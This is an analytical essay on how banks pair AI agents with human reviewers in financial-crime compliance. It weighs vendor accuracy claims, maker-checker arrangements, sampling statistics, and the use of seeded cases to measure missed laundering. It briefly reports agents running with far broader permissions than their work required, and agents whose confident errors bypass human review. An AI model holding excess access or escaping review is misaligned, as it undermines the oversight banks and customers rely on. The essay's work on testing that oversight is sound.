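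| Second agent | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves | Cases still missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, new prompt, same summary | Skipped steps, slips that vary between runs, errors it overlooks only in its own draft | The model's lasting misunderstandings; anything the summary omits or misstates | 22 |
| Different model, same summary | The above, and misunderstandings peculiar to the first model | Misunderstandings that most models share; anything the summary omits or misstates | 19 |
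| Different model that retrieves the original records | The above, and omissions or false statements in the summary | Misunderstandings that most models share; facts that the records lack or the agent fails to retrieve | 10 |

Giving the checker access to the records prevents more misses here than changing the model. The same model would miss only about 13 cases if it checked the account records, fewer than a different model that read only the summary. But this assumes that the first agent left out the fourth cash deposit by accident. If it left the deposit out because the model treats small cash deposits as unimportant, the same model may see it in the records and ignore it again. To guard against both kinds of omission, a bank needs a checker that uses a different model and reads the original records.

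Research on real agent errors also suggests that checking claims against records matters. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the causes of 190 wrong answers from financial agents. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence accounted for 76%, and errors in arithmetic or accounting identities for 1%. A language model judge accepted 120 of the 190 answers, while a system that compared the claims with tables from company filings and applied fixed rules accepted 21.

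That system also rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers, while the judge rejected 12, and it gave no verdict on 67 of the 357 total answers. Because the judge had no access to the filing tables, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of fixed rules from the benefit of better evidence. A bank would often get both benefits together, because software needs access to an account to compare a summary with it.

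An agent with access to the records must still search for the right ones. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates errors of search from errors of judgement and notes that a judge cannot recover a passage the search missed. Some errors remained even when the judge had all the evidence. If the checking agent reuses the first agent's search terms, or both agents query a database that lacks the fourth branch's deposits, both will find only three deposits and the check will appear to confirm the first agent's result.

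## How compliance departments pair agents with people

Compliance departments already use agents on live cases, where there are no known correct answers to check the work against. Most published accounts come from companies that sell the agents or advise banks on installing them. These accounts are fairly detailed about how work passes between agent and person but give much less detail about how many errors get through.

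### A person approves what the agent recommends

Sardine, which sells fraud and compliance software, has published one of the fullest descriptions of how agents and people share this work. *The Agentic Oversight Framework* (Taylor, Ranjan and colleagues) explains how Sardine's agents review new customers whose details don't match. Suppose someone applies for a payment card and the date of birth on the application differs from the one on file. The card company asks for an identity document and a selfie, and somebody has to decide whether the mismatch is a typing mistake or a sign of a stolen identity.

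Before the agent handles such cases, the company gives it the written procedures, or a sample of past reviews in which compliance officers explain their decisions. The agent then runs in the background for a while so the company can compare its answers with the officers'.

On a live case, the agent gathers the identity document, any sanctions alerts, news reports and data about the customer's device. It works through the checks in the procedures and recommends approving, declining or escalating. The compliance officer sees the recommendation, a short explanation, links to the data and a summary of the agent's steps. The officer can accept the recommendation, reject it or investigate further. The system logs every screen the agent opened, any other models it consulted and the agent's reasons. It also logs the officer's name and decision, the time and any comments.

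Taylor and colleagues describe this pairing as the four-eyes principle, with the agent and the officer as the two reviewers. The agent's review primes the officer's check, and the log records the agent's work in much more detail than the officer's. An auditor could see from the log which documents the agent opened, but not whether the officer followed any of the links.

At one of Sardine's clients, reviewing a sanctions alert used to take 5 to 20 minutes and now takes about 30 seconds, with an officer still making the final decision. A common name can produce more than 60 matches against lists of politicians and other prominent people. An officer who has only those 30 seconds can read the agent's conclusion but can't check the matches.

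### What "100% precision" means

Taylor and colleagues also report that in some cases the agents achieved "100% precision", compared with less than 95% for people working under a four-eyes process. This is a vendor's figure for its own product. It comes from more than three months of live use at several institutions, but they don't give the number of cases or explain how they measured the human reviewers' precision.

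To test the agent that reviewed new customers, a compliance officer checked all its recommendations to approve or decline, and agreed with 100% of the approvals and 90% of the declines. The 100% figure is the agent's precision on approvals, which is the share of approved customers whom the officer also considered acceptable. Precision can be high without much skill. If one applicant in 1,000 is a criminal, an agent that approves everyone has a precision of 99.9%.

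The officer's opinion also determined which decisions were correct, so a forged passport that deceived both the agent and the officer would count as a correct approval. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the agent let in no bad actors, but the test can only show that the officer didn't notice any.

The cases where the agent and the officer disagreed are more informative. The officer overturned one in ten declines, so the human check helped some innocent customers. The officer overturned no approvals, which could mean that the approvals were all correct or that the officer had stopped checking them carefully.

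Even in this framework, having a person approve every case is partly a starting arrangement. Once the compliance team trusts the agent, it may let the agent decide some lower-risk alerts, with people reviewing only a sample. Sardine's *How to deploy trustworthy AI agents for financial crime*, a 2026 follow-up, lists a fully autonomous mode for low-risk alerts alongside one in which a person decides.

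### A drafting agent with its own checker

Writing up a suspicious case takes longer than clearing a name match. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports, the American name for the reports banks send to the financial intelligence unit. Software first turns the raw transactions and customer records into structured summaries. One agent identifies the likely type of crime, and a planning agent then calls on specialist agents, for example for unusual locations or payment volumes. Another agent writes the draft.

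A checking agent then compares the draft with the specialists' findings and flags anything that is missing or doesn't match. It also checks amounts, dates and names against the structured data, and checks the text against regulatory standards and earlier approved reports. An investigator edits the result and decides what to file.

This should catch a drafting agent that writes £14,000 where the data have £40,000. But the specialists and the checker all depend on the software used in the first step. If it drops one of the café's deposits, the checker will find no discrepancy, and only an investigator who goes back to the account might notice.

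Six investigators at a fintech company gave the drafts average ratings of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these ratings by 5 and reported that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time. Nobody appears to have timed the work. An efficiency rating of 3.06 is about the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5, so "moderately useful" would be a fairer summary.

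The incomplete drafts may have an advantage, though, because an investigator who has to supply the missing 30% must open the case, but could sign a finished report without reading it. Naik and colleagues avoided an "approve-and-go" design and expected investigators to rework the text.

### Four cases in five without a reviewer

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system that checks the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. Previously, people and simple rules handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. Now agents verify documents, retrieve credit bureau data and work out which extra checks the policy requires. A coordinating agent then passes, refers or rejects the application. About four in five cases finish the same day without human review, and people deal with the rest within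 a week.

Much of the paper by Guda and colleagues is about how decisions are recorded. Each action carries a case number, and in the reference design the software tests whether the full basis for the decision can be reconstructed from that number. If something is missing, the case goes to a person. They prove that, under stated assumptions, a case passes this test only if it meets all five of their control requirements, such as using an approved policy. They add that a complete record can still contain a wrong decision, and they give no error rate for the decisions.

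The most serious failure began when the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. While the new policy was awaiting a person's approval for the agents' use, the agents kept applying the old one and put customers through a check that the bank no longer required. The agents' monitoring didn't catch this, but internal audit did.

A second agent, or a person working from the same policy store, would have confirmed each of these decisions. The auditors could find the error because they compared the agents' work with something the agents did not have. The delay also arose at a human approval step meant to keep bad policies out, which is slightly awkward for the four-eyes principle.

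### What banks themselves report

Banks have published less about their own arrangements than vendors. First National Bank of Omaha told American Banker that agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts for fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a regional bank's agent that writes reports on the source of customers' wealth, and a trial of another agent that writes investigation reports.

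The accounting firm KPMG, which sells help with AI compliance projects, commissioned interviews with 20 compliance leaders in American banking. *Mind the gaps*, its report, says that AI fills in 50% to 70% of the text of some suspicious activity reports, and that agents remove 80% to 90% of false alarms in sanctions screening. The screening figure can't be judged without knowing how many real matches the agents missed, because an agent that closed every alert would remove all the false alarms.

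### When the agent checks the analysts

An agent can also review people's decisions. Flagright's product page, *Turn your QA SOP into AI agent*, advertises an agent that reads every closed case instead of the usual quality assurance sample.

A bank using Flagright's agent uploads its quality assurance procedures, which the agent turns into criteria that staff can adjust. The bank then tests the agent on old cases and compares its scores with human reviewers' scores. In live use, the agent looks for skipped steps, missing documents and unsupported conclusions. It also reviews cases that analysts dismissed, and its verdict can reopen an investigation. Flagright advertises ten-minute case reviews but gives no accuracy figures. Comparing the agent with past reviewers is a sensible first test, but an agent that matches them perfectly will also miss the errors they missed.

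The same agent could work in quality control, reading the analyst's reasons before the closure takes effect, while there may still be money in the account, but each mistaken objection would delay a closure. A bank could also have the agent reach its own conclusion from the account before seeing the analyst's reasons, which costs much less than having a second person do so.

Taylor and colleagues recommend agents for this role because people get tired and numb from repetitive files. That is a fair argument for having an agent check whether the analyst followed the procedure. It is a weaker argument for having an agent decide whether the story about the van is plausible, since an agent can make the same wrong judgement consistently.

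### What a clean sample proves

To compare full coverage with a sample, the bank needs to know how much a sample can reveal. Suppose a share *p* of all closures is wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen closures include no wrong ones is approximately (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% upper limit, set this chance to 5%:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%.

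In the earlier example of 10,200 alerts, an analyst working alone misses 20 of the 200 suspicious cases and wrongly escalates 500 innocent ones. The analyst therefore closes 9,520 alerts, including the 20 suspicious ones.

| Closures sampled, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong closures this would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 900 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 280 |
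| 300 | 1.0% | About 95 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 28 |

An error rate of 1% would mean 95 wrong closures, nearly half of all the suspicious cases. The actual number is 20, and a sample of 300 will contain none of them about 53% of the time. So the bank is slightly more likely than not to get a perfect score while missing one suspicious case in ten. All this assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong closure in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate as high as about 2%.

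Berkovic's *AML Quality Assurance*, a guide from the compliance-agent vendor Sphinx, warns against sampling a fixed percentage of cases. Five percent of 200 alerts is only ten files, and even if all ten are clean, the true error rate could be as high as about a quarter. Five percent of 500,000 is 25,000 files, probably more than the bank needs. According to Berkovic, no American regulator sets a minimum sample or publishes a benchmark error rate. He recommends sampling from closed alerts, because that is where the missed cases are, and reporting random samples separately from those that target risky cases.

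### What full coverage adds

Suppose an agent reads all 9,520 closures, recognises 12 of the 20 wrong ones and mistakenly objects to 5% of the 9,500 correct ones. It flags 487 cases, of which about one in 40 is a real miss. At half an hour each, reviewing the flags takes a person about 240 hours and finds 12 launderers. Reviewing 300 random closures at the same pace takes 150 hours and finds fewer than one on average. Full coverage is much better on these numbers, provided the people who review the flags stay attentive when 39 out of 40 are false alarms.

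The agent consistently misses the other eight cases, perhaps because each involves an importer whose invoices look normal and the agent accepts such invoices. It can read these files every night for a year without flagging them. Eight customers will still be laundering money, even though the bank can report that it reviewed 100% of closures and dealt with every error the agent found.

A person who reviews a sample of the closures that the agent passed might find the problem, but probably not soon. Even if the reviewer would recognise the scheme at once, a random sample of 300 has only about a 24% chance of including one of the eight. A sample that targets importers would be more likely to include one, but someone has to suspect importers first.

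No review of closed alerts, even by an agent that reads every one, can catch a transaction that should have raised an alert but did not. Berkovic describes an order of August 2026 in which FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit, fined UBS Financial Services $125 million. A spreadsheet had undercounted foreign currency transfers for about two years, so hundreds of transactions did not raise the alerts they should have.

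### Four ways to count the reviewers

People who work on these systems disagree, often without saying so, about whether the agent counts as one of the two required parties. The number of people who must look at a routine alert depends on which view the bank adopts.

| How the agent counts | People who look at a routine alert |
| --- | --- |
| As a tool, so its user is the maker and a second person must check | 2 |
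| As the maker, with one person as checker | 1 |
| As the checker of a person's work | 1 |
| As both maker and checker, with people taking exceptions | 0 |

On one view, **the agent is a tool**, like a spreadsheet that adds up deposits, so it can't count as a reviewer. The analyst who accepts its draft has made the decision, and a second person still needs to check it. The closest public statement of this view comes from Kunal Bisariya of TD Bank, who described AI as a filter that leads to conclusions but doesn't make decisions, as reported in SymphonyAI's *What is the reality of the AI Agents conversation?* (2026). He didn't call for a second person, so that requirement is an inference from his position.

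The argument works well for responsibility and fraud. The analyst can't blame the tool, and an analyst who controls the agent still has to get past a colleague. How well it works for catching errors depends on what the second person reads. In the earlier model with a flawed summary, about 12 cases got past two people who read only the summary, but only about 3 if the second person opened the records. The word "tool" also hides the fact that an agent chooses which figures the analyst sees, whereas a spreadsheet adds up the figures someone gives it.

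In Sardine's original framework, **the agent is the maker**. Many bankers seem to care mainly that a person acts last. One bank executive told KPMG that a computer can't be "the last actor on an audit log" for a decision on a suspicious activity report. Brian Borawski of M&T Bank wanted people firmly involved in these reports, account closures and other decisions with serious consequences for customers. Both positions allow for either one or two human reviewers.

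Whether one person is enough depends partly on what the bank did before. If one analyst used to close alerts, adding an agent gives each alert a second reading. If two people used to read each alert, the bank has replaced one of them, and the other now sees the agent's conclusion first, which can influence their judgment. Suppose the agent wrongly clears 20 suspicious alerts. An independent reviewer who misses 10% of such alerts would let 2 through, but reviewers who followed the agent as readily as the radiologists followed wrong suggestions would let through 11 to 16.

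Maker-checker no longer protects against fraud if the approver also controls the agent, and agents can have broad powers. Guda and colleagues found that their agents initially ran under accounts with far more permissions than the work required.

**The agent is the checker.** Taylor and colleagues also support this use, and Flagright sells it. Neither quite argues that an agent can satisfy a rule that demands a second person, and that argument would fail where the rule specifies natural persons. The arrangement has a good deal in its favour as a way to find errors, because the analyst forms a view without seeing the agent's answer and the agent can read the whole account.

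When the agent objects to an analyst's work, Flagright's system can send the follow-up task to that analyst or to a team leader. If it goes to the analyst, the maker decides whether the checker was right. That may be acceptable for a missing document, but a dishonest analyst will explain the objection away. The bank also needs a named person to answer for closures that the agent passes.

Some proposals have AI agents act as both maker and checker. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* recommends teams of agents that each include a quality assurance agent. People would handle only the most complex exceptions, typically less than 15% to 20% of cases, and check samples of the rest. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a similar prototype, built with a Danish fintech company, in which people are not the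 main counterpart in every decision. *Agentic AI in Banking* (Banerjee, 2025), written for the outsourcing firm WNS, goes further and proposes merging maker and checker into a single AI decision layer.

The case for this view is that people add little to routine files, so a bank can move them to the difficult ones. That is reasonable if the difficult files reach them, but the agents decide what counts as an exception. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, a case goes to a person when the agents refer it or when information or evidence is missing. If the file is complete and the agents are confident but wrong, no person sees it. In the last section's example, two agents from different developers that read the same summary missed 19 suspicious cases, and an exceptions team would see none of those.

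In May 2026 the OCC announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, whose triage system had automatically closed a very high percentage of all alerts (OCC, 2026). The OCC found that faults in the system's logic, data and method led it to close alerts that should have gone to a person. The OCC did not describe the system as an AI agent, and its criticism of a badly designed system doesn't show that regulators would reject a good one.

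McKinsey also suggests that one person can supervise 20 or more agents. If each agent finishes an alert in ten minutes, 20 agents finish 120 an hour. If 15% of those are exceptions, the supervisor has 18 to resolve, and these are supposed to be the bank's hardest cases. Spending the whole hour on them would allow just over three minutes each and leave no time to sample the other 102 alerts.

Banerjee's single layer removes even the second agent. He reports that automated validation halves error rates, but gives no data comparing one combined agent with two separate ones. If the layer misunderstands a rule, only later sampling is likely to catch the mistake.

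### The number that deployment reports leave out

None of these accounts gives a true miss rate, the share of suspicious cases that the agent and the person together let through. They report faster reviews, shorter queues, fewer false alarms and agreement with staff. The closest figure comes from a global bank in HKMA's case studies, which says its AI monitoring system (not an agent) detects two to four times as much suspicious activity as before, but this doesn't show how much the bank still misses.

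The omission isn't necessarily evasive, since banks seldom learn what they missed. They can, however, produce cases for which they do know the answer.

One way to estimate how many cases the agent and the person miss is to put made-up cases in the queue. Suppose a bank writes 200 realistic files on fictional customers who are laundering money and sends them through the whole process, from the agent's search to the person's decision. If 12 get through, the estimated miss rate is 6%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 10%. The bank should save the agent's recommendation and the person's decision separately, because the final result alone does not show which of them found the problem.

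The agent will get most of these files right, so they are an inefficient way to test the human checker. A bank can measure what the checker adds most directly by planting errors in the agent's drafts. For example, it could take 100 files and remove the fourth cash deposit from each summary while leaving it in the account records. If checkers approve 70 of these drafts, they catch 30% of this kind of omission.

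Such a test would also help to interpret how often reviewers overrule the agent. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff missing the errors of AI that is usually right. Berkovic similarly warns that an override rate near zero may mean that analysts are rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the agent is very good. Reviewers who almost never overrule the agent on real cases are probably paying attention if they reject most of the planted errors, and probably rubber-stamping if they accept them.

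Seeded cases can cover only schemes that their writers know, so they will miss any that are new to the bank. In the example, 200 made-up files would also double the number of suspicious cases in the queue, which may make reviewers more alert than usual. Spreading the files over a year would help a little. The bank must also make sure that nobody reports a fictitious customer to the authorities.

Real cases avoid some of these problems. Berkovic recommends setting aside closed alerts for other reviewers to investigate again without seeing the original decision. The bank must never use these alerts to adjust the agent, or it will be testing the agent on material it has already learned from. Blind re-review can find mistakes that nobody thought to write a test for. Berkovic calls it the only thing that can support a claim about misses, which goes slightly too far, because seeded cases can support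 one for known schemes.

Finding wrongly closed alerts takes many hours if the bank chooses cases at random. If 20 of 9,520 closures are wrong, reviewers would have to reinvestigate about 4,800 alerts to find ten of them, which would take 2,400 hours at half an hour each. Suppose instead that 12 of the 20 are among 1,000 closures for cash-heavy businesses that send money abroad. A random sample of 300 from this group would contain between three and four wrong closures on average and take 150 hours to review. The bank could then estimate the number of wrong closures in the group, though it would still need a smaller random sample of the other closures.

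The new reviewers should start from the account records, not the agent's summary, or they will miss whatever it left out. Even then, they will miss some cases and disagree about others. Berkovic suggests that reviewers regularly score the same set of files to see how far they differ. If two experienced investigators can't agree on whether the café case should have been escalated, the problem may be the bank's rules for judging such cases.

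The bank can also test an agent by giving it the same case twice, or the same case with only the customer's name changed, and checking whether the answer changes. This is hard to do with people because they remember the file. A stable answer can still be wrong, so this test supplements the others. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the bank needs to run all the tests again, because the earlier results describe an agent it no longer uses.
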